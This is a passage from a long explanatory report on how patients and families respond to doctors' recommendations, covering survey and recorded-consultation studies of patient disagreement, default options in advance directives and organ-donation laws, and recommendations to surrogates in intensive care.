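| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
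| Would ask questions | 93.1% |
| Would discuss their preferences | 94.0% |
| Would voice disagreement if they felt it | 14.0% |
| Felt able to disagree | 79.0% |
| Thought disagreement was socially acceptable | 14.0% |
| Thought disagreement would lead to a good outcome | 15.2% |

Most respondents believed they could disagree but expected it to go badly. Among those who would not disagree, 51.5% worried that disagreeing might interfere with getting the care they wanted, 47.2% feared being seen as difficult, and 40.0% thought it would damage their relationship with the doctor.

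Patients seem to find it much easier to mention a preference before the doctor has recommended something that conflicts with it. A man may readily tell his urologist that he dreads incontinence, yet say nothing when the urologist then recommends surgery. This may help explain why so many of the German psychiatric inpatients gave up a drug they had just chosen after learning that their doctor favoured the other one.

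Nearly 70% of respondents wanted to share decisions equally with their doctor. Even if everyone willing to disagree belonged to this group, about four in five of its members would still have kept quiet. Age, race, education and income did not predict who would speak up. People who preferred to make their own medical decisions were twice as likely as others to say they would disagree, but they made up only 11.1% of the sample.

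The 14% figure probably makes patients look more reluctant to disagree than they are. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted only an average of 5 or more as willingness, so undecided people counted as unwilling. But the researchers used the same cut-off for asking questions, so it can't explain the large difference between willingness to ask questions and willingness to disagree. The respondents were also a convenience sample reacting to a hypothetical illness, and people may be more or less willing to disagree when the illness is real.

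Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2014) argue in *Power imbalance prevents shared decision making* that more information won't be enough to make patients speak if they stay quiet because they fear the consequences. They reviewed 44 studies of what stops patients from taking part and concluded that patients need both knowledge and power, and that power is harder to get. Even doctors report feeling pressure to be compliant when they become patients, despite having the knowledge. Some patients are glad to leave the decision to the doctor, but the review suggests that many feel unable to take part rather than unwilling. Others may hold back because they are afraid of making the wrong choice, although *Barriers and facilitators to shared decision-making in hospitals from policy to practice* rates the evidence for this as weak.

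### Does disagreeing lead to worse care?

Two Dutch experiments show that doctors diagnose less accurately when a patient behaves badly. In Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues' (2017) *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis*, 63 doctors in their final year of family medicine training diagnosed patients who behaved either neutrally or in a difficult way. According to Management in Practice, they were 42% more likely to misdiagnose the difficult patients in complex cases and 6% more likely in simple ones. Time to reflect improved their accuracy but did not make up for the effect of the behaviour.

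*Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 74 hospital trainees diagnosed eight written cases, half with a difficult patient and half with a neutral one. Each case had a difficult and a neutral version with identical medical details, and each trainee read only one of them. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41 for difficult patients and 0.51 for neutral ones, though the trainees spent about the same time on both. Afterwards they remembered more of the difficult patients' behaviour (26% against 18%) and slightly fewer of their medical findings (30% against 33%). The researchers think that coping with the behaviour used up attention that the trainees needed for the diagnosis.

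These results give only limited support to the Californian patients' fears. The difficult patients in the first experiment were aggressive, questioned the doctor's competence or ignored advice. IrishHealthPro reports that those in the second included people who threatened the doctor or accused him of discrimination. Someone who says "I'd rather try physiotherapy first" does none of these things. Patients also usually disagree about treatment after the doctor has made the diagnosis, so their disagreement could distort only later diagnoses.

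Neither experiment tested polite disagreement, so they don't show that it is safe either. They also didn't test whether a reputation follows the patient. A doctor who writes "difficult" in the notes might influence colleagues who have never met the patient, but the trainees in the second experiment only read about strangers.

Open disagreement seems unpleasant. Among hospital patients whose ward round touched on a sensitive topic, those who disagreed with the doctors were more likely to be dissatisfied, according to *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round*. Disagreement may have caused the dissatisfaction, but patients who were already unhappy with their care may also have been more willing to disagree. In one recorded case, the chief physician wanted to replace a patient's diazepam, a sedative, with lorazepam, and said he had seen two people die from diazepam. The patient objected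 that lorazepam had once been followed by hallucinations and delirium.

### The pressure not to signal distrust

Patients might defer because they believe the doctor knows best. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, show that people also follow advice they distrust, even when they have the same information as the adviser. They paired strangers, mostly in Pittsburgh, as adviser and chooser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries, each decided by a die roll. Lottery A's prizes included a $20 shopping voucher where lottery B had a chocolate bar, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred A's prizes.

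Some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser took lottery B, and most of them recommended it. Some of these advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest by writing on the advice form that it was in their interest for the chooser to pick B. The chooser then read the form, which listed all the prizes, and decided while the adviser watched.

Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, 53% took it if they did not know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. In a repeat of the experiment with more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the share who took B from 36% to 82%.

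Once the adviser has admitted that she gains if the chooser takes B, her advice sounds like a request for a favour, and both of them know that rejecting the advice means refusing her. Sah and colleagues compare this to walking past a beggar. Choosers did not seem to be acting out of kindness, since disclosure left them less pleased with their choice in the first experiment.

*Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by the same researchers, adds another reason. A patient who declines to join a drug trial might simply dislike risk. But if the doctor has just said that the drug company pays her for each recruit, refusing may sound like accusing her of corruption, and the patient may agree to join to avoid that. This worry was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. Disclosure also has varying effects on trust, and the paper cites other research in which it increased trust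 in the adviser.

People resisted advice more easily when the adviser did not know they had been told about the adviser's conflict of interest. In one experiment, 92% followed the advice to take option B when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. When a written note from the researchers disclosed it instead, 72% took B if the note said the adviser knew about the disclosure, and 47% did if it said the adviser did not know.

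Another experiment tested the effect of privacy. Some choosers decided in front of the adviser and could change their minds after the adviser left, while others made their only decision after the adviser left. The table covers choosers whose adviser recommended B.

| When the chooser decided | Took B, conflict not disclosed | Took B, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
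| Same choosers, after the adviser left | 28% | 50% |
| Only after the adviser left | 15% | 59% |

Of the choosers who had given in to an adviser with a disclosed conflict of interest, 43% changed their minds when alone, so they had made their first choice partly because the adviser would see it. But half of this group still ended up with the worse lottery. Their privacy was also incomplete, because the adviser would learn their final choice some days later from whether a $5 voucher arrived. Without disclosure, privacy made little difference (28% against 15%), and in groups of about 25 people that could easily be chance. So the experiment doesn't show that patients would reject much more advice if they decided at home, unless the doctor had told them she stood to gain.

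Giving up a chance at a shopping voucher to please a stranger is also much easier than having an unwanted operation. But the choosers would not need their adviser again, while a patient may depend on the same doctor for years.

### What refusal sounds like

Patients can show reluctance without saying that they disagree. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk in fine detail, have found that silence means something different after a diagnosis than after a recommendation, as Stivers and Tate (2022) explain in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*. A patient who hears "It's a virus" doesn't have to reply, but both sides expect the patient to accept a recommendation aloud, usually with "okay" or "all right". When the patient says nothing, or only "mm-hm", the doctor takes it as resistance and gives reasons for the treatment, asks whether it sounds okay, or sometimes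 changes the plan.

Analysts call silence and minimal replies passive resistance. Active resistance means questioning, challenging or rejecting the recommendation. Patients ask questions such as "So there's no medicine?" more often than they refuse outright. Stivers and Tate report active resistance rates of 10% to 22% in primary care and up to 40% in children's neurology, where parents do the resisting. The primary care rates are close to the 14% of survey respondents who said they would voice disagreement, but the two aren't directly comparable because some of the recorded patients had nothing to disagree with, and asking a question is milder than stating a disagreement.

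Ford, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment*, studied 52 recorded visits to English GPs for depression, anxiety or stress. In 23 of the visits, the GPs made 33 recommendations for antidepressants or talking therapy. Patients accepted only eight (24%) straight away. The paper's table lists the other 25 (76%) as resisted, though the paper gives the share as 67% elsewhere. About three-quarters of the resistance was passive. Patients who resisted actively said they disliked taking medicines, feared becoming dependent on them, didn't want group therapy or doubted that the treatment would work.

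One patient was finding it harder to keep up a brave face. The GP asked whether something to lift the patient's mood might be a good idea. After 2.2 seconds of silence, the patient replied, "Well I could", then added, "I'm not one to take a load of tablets anyway", and supposed that something to pick them up might be all right. The GP heard reluctance and suggested counselling instead, although the reply, taken literally, was closer to yes than to no.

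The coding may exaggerate how often patients disagreed, because a silent patient could also be thinking, upset or waiting to hear more. This patient, for example, was sniffling after the GP mentioned counselling. A rate of 67% or 76% therefore means only that most patients did not readily agree, not that most objected.

### How doctors respond

The GPs studied by Ford and colleagues often gave way when patients actively resisted a recommendation, though judging by the percentages there were only about six such cases. In half of them the GP dropped the recommendation, and in a third the GP addressed the patient's concern. In the remaining case, the two negotiated at length.

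That patient had said that they wanted neither therapy nor medication. The GP asked whether something might improve their mood, and later how they could know that therapy wouldn't help if they hadn't tried it. The patient called the GP "wonderful" but did not agree. The GP then asked the patient only to think about it, and then to take a telephone number, which would not commit them to anything. When the patient still didn't answer, the GP asked, "Would you appease me?" and began writing the number down. The patient thanked the GP and left with the number.

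The GP began by asking what the patient would consider and ended by announcing what the GP was going to do. The GPs phrased 60% of their recommendations in a way that left the decision to the patient, with questions such as "Would you like to try medication?", but a patient who says no may still face persistent pressure. The GP's last appeal also relied on their relationship rather than on any benefit from therapy. The choosers in Pittsburgh similarly felt they owed their adviser a favour.

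In 76% of the cases where patients at first resisted, they eventually received a prescription or the details of a therapy service, or agreed to change their dose. Most of the recommendations were for talking therapy, which patients had to arrange themselves, so many may have accepted a telephone number to end the discussion without being persuaded. The recordings don't show which patients called the service, and patients often fail to follow advice they have accepted.

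Patients can also resist more strongly when a clinician persists. *Communication practices for delivering health behaviour change conversations in primary care* reviewed studies of clinicians advising patients about matters such as smoking and weight, and found this pattern in most of those that examined it. Clinicians did better when they linked weight to a health problem the patient already cared about. Others avoided conflict by changing the subject, for example from smoking to medication. Explicit resistance is fairly uncommon, even on a topic as sensitive as weight. *The Basis of Patient Resistance to Opportunistic Discussions About Weight* found 45 instances in 237 recordings of GPs advising patients to lose weight.

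The way a doctor words a recommendation may affect how much patients resist it. In research cited by Stivers and Tate, parents agreed to vaccinations more often when the paediatrician announced that the child needed three shots than when she asked whether they were comfortable with vaccinating. Patients generally resist more when the wording is more open. Such wording may make them feel free to object, or doctors may choose it when they already expect an objection.

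Patients who resist often change their treatment. When parents resist a plan that doesn't include antibiotics, American and Chinese doctors are more likely to prescribe them inappropriately. Children's neurologists who meet resistance to a change of medicine sometimes offer an alternative or postpone the decision until the next visit. Patients seldom have to demand anything to get their way. In 68 visits by adults with coughs, colds and similar infections, only one patient asked outright for antibiotics, although nine lobbied for them indirectly, for instance by saying the drugs had worked before. Other patients mention a holiday or an important day at work, and the doctor infers that they want a quick cure.

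Patients seem passive partly because of what researchers measure. OPTION scores, for example, can miss a patient who changes the plan by staying silent for two seconds. But silent resistance gives the patient only uncertain control, because it works only if the doctor notices it and gives way. A doctor who misreads the silence may also drop a treatment the patient would have accepted.

Quiet resistance also makes the figures on how often patients follow advice harder to interpret. Some patients who seem to have followed their doctor's recommendation had first influenced it, as the patient who disliked tablets did. The patient who took the telephone number would also look compliant in the notes, despite saying no for most of the visit.

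## How much do default options decide in medical and end-of-life choices?

Many medical forms and registers have a default option, which takes effect if the person makes no active choice. In some countries, a person who never registers a decision about organ donation counts as a donor, and in others as a non-donor. The default affects what many people end up with, even though nobody has openly recommended it and everyone can still choose the alternative.

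### Why people keep the default

One explanation for why people keep the default is that doing so takes no effort, while changing it may mean finding a form and thinking about their own death. People may also read the default as advice from whoever set it, as McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein argued in 2006. A third explanation is loss aversion. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the default determines what counts as a loss.

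Suppose a dying patient values pain relief at 6 points and extra weeks of life at 5, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. She would keep whichever type of care is the default. Switching from comfort care to life-extending care would bring a gain of 5 points and a loss that feels like 12, while switching the other way would bring a gain of 6 and a loss that feels like 10. She would give up a life-extending default only if she valued relief more than twice as much as extra time.

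In an online experiment published in 2003, 161 people were asked to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to decide whether to be organ donors. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate, even though changing the answer took only one click. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed, so only the non-donor default changed people's choices much.

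*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated the research by McKenzie and colleagues with 602 Americans and added a group that saw no default. Participants still drew conclusions about what the policymakers wanted. They also saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling people than to a default of enrolling them. Making everyone a donor by default may therefore seem a clearer recommendation than making no one a donor by default.

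### Preselected answers in advance directives

An advance directive records what treatment a person wants if they become too ill to decide. Kressel, Chapman and Leventhal (2007), in *The Influence of Default Options on the Expression of End-of-Life Treatment Preferences*, mailed one of three versions to outpatients aged 65 or older and received 106 replies. In the first version, patients indicated when they would want doctors to withhold treatment, so the default was treatment. In the second, they indicated when they would want treatment, so the default was no treatment. In the third, they had to choose for each situation.

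Patients favoured treatment more in the first version than in the second, with the third in between (p = .03). The version explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. Just 27% of the patients replied, and the survey did not bind their doctors.

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly gave 132 outpatients with incurable lung diseases one of three versions of a real advance directive. All three offered the same choices. One version had comfort care and refusal of life-sustaining treatments, such as a feeding tube, already marked with an X. Another had life-extending care and acceptance of those treatments marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could change a preselected answer by crossing it out and initialling another, and they knew their form had been assigned at random.

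Halpern's team later repeated the experiment with 515 seriously ill patients, most of them with cancer, at 20 clinics in two Pennsylvania health systems. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports the results. The table covers the patients who returned a completed form, 94 in the first trial and 264 in the second.

| Preselected answer | Chose comfort care, first trial | Chose comfort care, second trial |
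|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% (54 of 85) |
| None | 61% | 49.5% (45 of 91) |
| Life-extending care | 43% | 37.5% (33 of 88) |

The gap between the two defaults was 34 percentage points in the first trial and 26 in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike and nobody rejected an answer just because it was the default, 43% of patients in the first trial would choose comfort care on any form, 23% would not choose it on any form, and the other 34% would choose differently depending on the form. Under the same assumptions, the choice depended on the form for 26% of patients in the second trial.

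These effects are similar in size to those of a doctor's contrary advice. When the form defaulted to life extension instead of being blank, about 30% of the patients who would otherwise have chosen comfort care did not choose it in the first trial, and about 24% in the second. In the experiments where a doctor opposed people's first choice, between 16% and 57% switched.

The defaults also affected choices about specific treatments. In the first trial, 54% of patients with the comfort form refused a feeding tube, compared with 26% of those with the life-extending form. For resuscitation, the figures were 42% and 20%. The pattern was similar for ventilators, dialysis and intensive care, but those differences could be due to chance.

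Many patients never returned a valid form, including almost half of those in the second trial. This could bias the comparison if return rates differed between groups. The researchers therefore also analyzed everyone assigned a form, counting those who didn't return a valid one as not choosing comfort care. By this count, 50%, 47% and 31% chose it in the first trial, and 33.9%, 28.5% and 22.0% in the second. These gaps are smaller, partly because a default can't influence patients who don't complete the form.

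Small studies with striking results are easier to publish, so the early findings may be exaggerated. Researchers dispute how much this publication bias inflates the apparent power of nudges, which are changes in presentation that leave every option open. The second trial found a smaller gap, which could mean that the first overestimated the effect, but could also be due to chance. Publication bias probably does not explain the whole effect, because the second trial was much larger and its researchers also published results that disappointed them.

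Defaults have less power over people who strongly prefer another option. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* tested similar forms with Chinese cancer patients. With no default, only 16.3% chose comfort care. Preselecting it doubled that share to 32.6%, but about two-thirds of patients still rejected it. Halpern and colleagues note that when the American government introduced drug coverage for older people with a default deductible of $250, most people chose plans with no deductible.

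### Did the forms change patients' care?

Over a median follow-up of 18 months in the second trial, patients spent about as long alive and out of hospital with the comfort default (a median of 554 days) as with the life-extending one (550 days). The researchers also found no differences in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions or the cost of inpatient care. Scott Halpern, who led the trial, had expected comfort defaults to improve quality of life, lower costs or leave patients more satisfied with their planning, according to *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020).

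One reason may be that too few choices changed. Among all the patients, the share choosing comfort care was only 12 percentage points higher with the comfort default than with the life-extending one. Even if doctors had followed every directive exactly, the defaults would have changed the care of at most about one patient in eight. The effect would be smaller than that because the treatment choices apply only when a patient can no longer decide.

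Families may also give less weight to a choice that someone else preselected. For the conference poster *Choices Influenced by Defaults*, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) paired 1,706 people as imaginary patients and spouses. Some patients completed a directive with comfort care preselected, and the researchers told their spouses about the default. Patients and spouses then imagined that the patient would die without life-sustaining treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter.

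Making comfort care the default in an advance directive doubled the odds that patients recorded a preference for it. But it also raised by about 30% the odds that the patient or spouse later overrode the directive, partly because they had less confidence in it. Compared with directives that had no default, only those in which the patient had kept the comfort default were overridden more often.

This may exaggerate what happens in hospitals, because the scenario gave everyone a reason to abandon comfort care, and a real family may not know that a form had preselected answers. Still, a directive does little for a patient if the people at the bedside doubt that it expresses what the patient wanted.

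### Defaults that act on the doctor

Hospitals can also set defaults for doctors, without showing the patient any form. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) tested such a default in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, at 11 American hospitals that adopted it at different times. Palliative care specialists relieve symptoms and help patients decide what they want from treatment, but usually a doctor has to request their help. In the trial, the hospital's system automatically ordered a consultation for patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and the doctor could cancel it.

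Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation under the default, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Consultations also happened about a day earlier under the default. The default did not shorten hospital stays, the trial's main aim, and a similar share of patients died in hospital. But the odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40% higher, and the odds of going to a hospice 30% higher.

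Nobody had preselected either of those decisions. The specialists probably raised them with patients or their families, who may have agreed after a conversation they would not otherwise have had. A default on the doctor's screen can therefore affect end-of-life decisions even if the patient never learns of it. The trial doesn't show whether these patients understood their options better or followed a different professional's advice.

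HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* describes hospitals that ordered palliative care automatically, which saved doctors the effort of placing an order. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of these orders, but more than half of the patients never saw a specialist, perhaps because the hospitals had too few.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise in consultations in a trial of 562 outpatients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had identified from their medical records. With automatic orders, 44% had a palliative care consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Fewer received cancer drugs near the end of life (6% against 16%). Doctors had to give a reason for cancelling an order, which may account for part of the difference.

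### Organ donation

In organ donation, many steps can come between a default and its intended result. Under an opt-in rule, people become potential donors only if they register or otherwise consent, while an opt-out rule presumes consent unless they object. The researchers who ran the 2003 online experiment also compared European countries and found that consent averaged 98% in those with opt-out rules and about 15% in those with opt-in rules (recounted in Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*).

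Consent was more than six times as high under opt-out rules, but actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant services, the 2003 analysis estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules, a difference of about 16%.

The 15% consent figure for opt-in countries counts people who actively agreed to donate, while the 98% figure for opt-out countries counts people who did not object. *Nudging to donate organs* argues that such figures don't show that people in opt-out countries are more willing to donate.

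Relatives can often prevent organ donation even when the default is to donate. According to *Assessing the influence of affective attitudes, demography and blood donor status*, most opt-out countries use a "soft" system, in which doctors need the family's permission if the dead person never registered a decision. A few have moved to a "hard" system, in which the family has no veto.

Suppose that 15% of people in a country register as donors. When doctors ask the families of potential donors, 90% agree if the person had registered and 40% agree if not, so 47.5% agree overall. The country then switches to opt-out and 2% of people object, which raises official consent from 15% to 98%. But if the same 15% still register, and families of people who neither register nor object still agree 40% of the time, almost the same number of organs become available.

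*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that, among potential donors in England whose registration status was known, 37% had opted in by 2025 and about 3% had opted out. That leaves about 60% with no registered decision to guide their families.

Doctors can also limit the effect of the law, since some hesitate to remove organs when a default is the only basis for consent. Hospitals also need trained staff to identify possible donors, speak to families and arrange transplants, and some organs have no suitable recipient.

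Comparing donation in a country before and after it changes its rule is a better test than comparing countries with different hospitals and customs. Dallacker and colleagues studied Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out organ donation. The odds of donation had been rising by about 2.7% a year regardless of the rule. Apart from this trend, switching was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a margin of error from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. In their main analysis, the data were about 160 times more likely if the switch had no effect than if it had one. Donations also did not begin to rise faster after the switch.

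The study by Dallacker and colleagues is strong evidence that switching to opt-out organ donation doesn't have a large average effect, but only five of the 39 opt-out countries they considered had usable data. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* found a substantial increase in two of those five, Argentina and Wales. It compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had kept their existing law. Dallacker and colleagues instead compared each country with its own earlier trend and averaged the results. If donations were slowing elsewhere at the same time, a switch could have helped without producing a visible rise.

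A later study, *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in rules, and found a small average rise in deceased donors that could be due to chance. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), was more favourable to opt-out rules, but it too treated them as one influence among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that the before-and-after studies in that review did not account for donations that were already rising.

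Experience in the Netherlands suggests that an opt-out law may influence families. In 2020, the last and best year of the opt-in system, 48% of the families whom doctors approached agreed to donation. This rose to 60% in 2021 and was 56% in 2025. But governments often introduce other changes along with opt-out laws, such as publicity and more specialist staff, so the effect of the default is hard to isolate. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England Tell Us* cites recent evidence that legislation alone makes little or no discernible long-term difference.

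### No settled preference, or one overridden?

A large default effect could mean that people had no settled preference and constructed one when they saw the form, so the default did not override an existing wish. It could also mean that they knew what they wanted but kept the default because changing it took effort, seemed to go against advice or felt like a loss. In that case, the default shifts authority from the patient to whoever designed the form.

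Halpern and colleagues favour the first explanation for many of their patients. After patients in the first trial returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained the defaults, read back their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of the 95 chose to reconsider. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never returned a new form. Average satisfaction with the planning was also above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

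The small number of patients who objected after the phone call is only limited evidence that the forms overrode few firm preferences, because the call did not offer a fresh choice. By then the default had become the patient's own signed decision, and a completed directive needed two witnesses or a notary. The same effort and loss aversion that kept patients from crossing out an answer could have kept them from revising it. Asking them to complete a blank form after the explanation would have been a better test.

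Other evidence is ambiguous. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those who had to answer intuitively. Perhaps they already had preferences that further thought did not change. But the trial compared groups, so individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions without affecting the totals.

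A clearer test of whether defaults override patients' preferences would be to ask patients what they want twice, some weeks apart, and then randomly assign them a form with one answer preselected. If the default mainly changes the choices of patients whose two answers differed, it is supplying an answer where they had no settled preference. If it also changes the choices of many who answered the same way both times, and they return to that answer on a later blank form, it has overridden what they wanted. The experiments with contrary medical advice recorded patients' first preference only once, so their results can't distinguish a weak preference from a firm one that the patient gave up.

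## How do doctors' recommendations affect families deciding in intensive care?

Many patients in intensive care are too ill or too heavily sedated to take part in decisions about their treatment, so a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for them. The surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient.

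NEJM Clinician describes a typical case that researchers invented for an experiment. A 72-year-old man has been in intensive care for three weeks with lung failure, kidney failure and a stroke. He has a 90% chance of dying in hospital, and if he survives he will not regain his independence. He once told his daughter that he wouldn't want that kind of life. She must now decide whether the doctors should continue life support.

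Unlike a man choosing a treatment for his own prostate cancer, the daughter has to judge what someone else would want, and she may have met the doctor only days ago. Few patients have discussed such a situation in detail with their families. Relatives also tend to be too optimistic about the patient's chances, and fear makes it harder for them to take in what the doctor tells them.

In the United States the surrogate has formal authority over the decision, but not everywhere else. *Family centeredness of care* reports a survey run through the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. Of 359 respondents, 65% said staff and family shared end-of-life decisions in their unit, and 21% said the family decided. Another 6% said families took no part, though most of these units informed the families.

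### What doctors and families discuss

Between 2000 and 2002, researchers recorded 51 meetings at four hospitals where doctors and families discussed major end-of-life decisions. They checked each recording for ten elements of shared decision making. Like the OPTION scale, the list includes explaining the alternatives and asking about values, but it also includes steps specific to families, such as discussing what role the family should play.

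Only one of the 51 meetings included all ten elements. The doctors explained the nature of the decision in every meeting, but they discussed the family's role in only 31% and checked whether the family had understood in only 25%. Meetings with less educated families included fewer elements. Families were somewhat more satisfied with the communication when the meeting included more of the elements.

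In *Family Conferences in the ICU Infrequently Address The Patient's Prognosis for Survival*, Hoffman found that a third of the family meetings studied included no statement about the patient's chances of survival, although more than 85% covered his quality of life or how well he might function. A surrogate who hears nothing about survival may have to infer the patient's chances from what the doctor recommends.

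Shared decision-making appears more complete in more recent meetings. *Prevalence and predictors of shared decision-making in goals-of-care clinician-family meetings* analysed 72 recordings from seven American hospitals, all about patients with critical neurological illness. The typical meeting contained seven of the ten elements of shared decision-making, but only 6% contained all ten. Clinicians checked the family's understanding in 86% of meetings. One hospital supplied 49 of the recordings, so the improvement may not extend to other hospitals.

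A good recommendation depends mainly on the patient's values. Scheunemann, Ernecoff and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician-Family Communication About Patients’ Values and Preferences in Intensive Care Units*, analysed 249 meetings about patients with severe lung failure. According to The Hospitalist, participants discussed the patient's values and preferences in 68.4% of the meetings, and surrogates were more likely than doctors to raise them. In 55.7% of the meetings, nobody discussed how those values applied to the decision. If that 55.7% includes every meeting in which values never came up, then in about 24% of the meetings participants discussed the patient's values but not how they applied to the decision.

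### Do surrogates want a recommendation?

White, Evans and colleagues (2009) wanted to know whether surrogates would like a doctor to advise the daughter of a fictional 72-year-old patient. For *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?*, they showed 169 surrogates of critically ill patients two videos that differed only in whether the doctor gave a recommendation. In one, he tells the daughter to choose what fits her father's values, which only she knows, according to ABC News' *End-of-Life Advice Not Always Welcome*. In the other, he says that her father probably wouldn't want the doctors to go on trying to keep him alive.

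Of the surrogates, 56% preferred the video with the recommendation, 42% preferred the video without it, and 2% had no preference. If surrogates in general were evenly divided, a sample of this size would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The result surprised J. Randall Curtis, then president of the American Thoracic Society, who had assumed that almost all families would want a recommendation. He told Medical Xpress (2009) that the study had changed his practice.

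Surrogates on both sides gave the same four kinds of reasons. They disagreed about whether a doctor should advise on a matter of life and death at all, and about whether advice would help or harm their relationship with the doctor, the decision itself, and the family's chances of living without regret.

Many surrogates didn't want a recommendation, even though the doctor in the video recommended what the father had said he wanted. The study doesn't show how they would react to a recommendation that conflicted with the patient's wishes, or whether hearing one would change their decision.

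Surrogates can want a doctor's recommendation without wanting the doctor to decide. Researchers asked 230 surrogates in San Francisco who should decide whether to end life support and who should choose which antibiotic to give for an infection.

| Who should decide | Ending life support | Choosing an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate alone | 10% | 1% |
| The surrogate, after considering the doctor's recommendation | 45% | 10% |
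| Both equally | 40% | 27% |
| The doctor, after considering the family's opinion | 3% | 25% |
| The doctor alone | 2% | 37% |

Most of these surrogates would let the doctor choose the antibiotic, but hardly any would let the doctor decide about life support. They seem to recognise that medical training qualifies a doctor much more for the first decision than for the second. Surrogates who trusted the doctor less wanted more control over life support.

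Advocates of recommending see such answers as strong support. *Physician Recommendations to Surrogates Crucial to Decision-Making near Life’s End, Experts Conclude*, a summary by the hospice company VITAS of a review of six studies, reports the argument that a doctor must give an opinion whether he makes the decision, shares it or leaves it to a surrogate who will consider his view. By that reasoning, only the 10% who would decide alone could do without a recommendation. But 42% of the surrogates who watched the videos preferred not to have one. Some people who say they would consider a doctor's opinion may mean his opinion of the patient's chances. They may also feel differently when they hear a doctor suggest that a father would rather die.

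### What doctors do

Brush, Rasinski and colleagues (2012) sent a survey to 1,000 American critical care doctors, and about two-thirds replied. NEJM Clinician reports that 93% thought it appropriate to give surrogates a recommendation about life support, and 67% felt very comfortable doing so. But the doctors varied widely in how often they said they gave one. Whether a family hears a recommendation, and what it is, may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty.

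Some doctors go well beyond recommending. *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions* (Batten, Weiss Goitiandia and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 101 doctors, nurses and other staff at three academic hospitals on the American West Coast. The staff described six ways doctors limit treatment they think will do the patient no good.

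| Approach | What the doctor does | Can the family choose otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Sets out the options, including less treatment, and what to expect from each | Yes |
| Recommending | Sets out the options and advises less treatment | Yes |
| Announcing a plan | Says what will happen and proceeds unless someone objects | Only by objecting |
| Openly not offering | Says that the patient will not have the treatment | No |
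| Silently withholding | Does not mention the treatment | No, because the family doesn't know about it |
| Using a hospital process | Asks an ethics committee, for example, to overrule the family | No |

Doctors who announce a plan often see it as a kindness. One intensive care doctor thought that even a recommendation could be too hard for families "because it's their decision again". This doctor preferred to explain why chest compressions would be unreasonable, pause, and then mention putting a do-not-resuscitate order in the chart. Another asked families what the patient had enjoyed and had said about such situations, then told them, "it's me as the treating physician making this decision".

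A family can still stop an announced plan, but only if someone realises they can object and is willing to. Patients who disagree with a doctor often keep quiet even when asked what they think. A frightened relative who hears a decision that sounds final seems even less likely to speak up. One social worker described a doctor who announces such plans confidently but is happy to back down if the family protests. Under that doctor, whether a patient receives chest compressions may depend on how forceful the relatives are.

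Doctors have even more control when they leave out a treatment without mentioning it. One hospital doctor had avoided calling in a kidney specialist when the one on duty seemed likely to offer dialysis. American professional guidance allows doctors to leave out a treatment only if it can't achieve its purpose, but some of the treatments that staff described leaving out had at least some chance of prolonging life.

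These accounts come from staff members, so they show that such practices exist but not how common they are. Some interviewees may have been describing colleagues they disapproved of. Doctors resort to these methods partly because American hospitals tend to keep adding treatment unless someone stops it. Shared decisions can take weeks of meetings, during which staff believe they are hurting a dying patient.

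### The effect of the doctor's words

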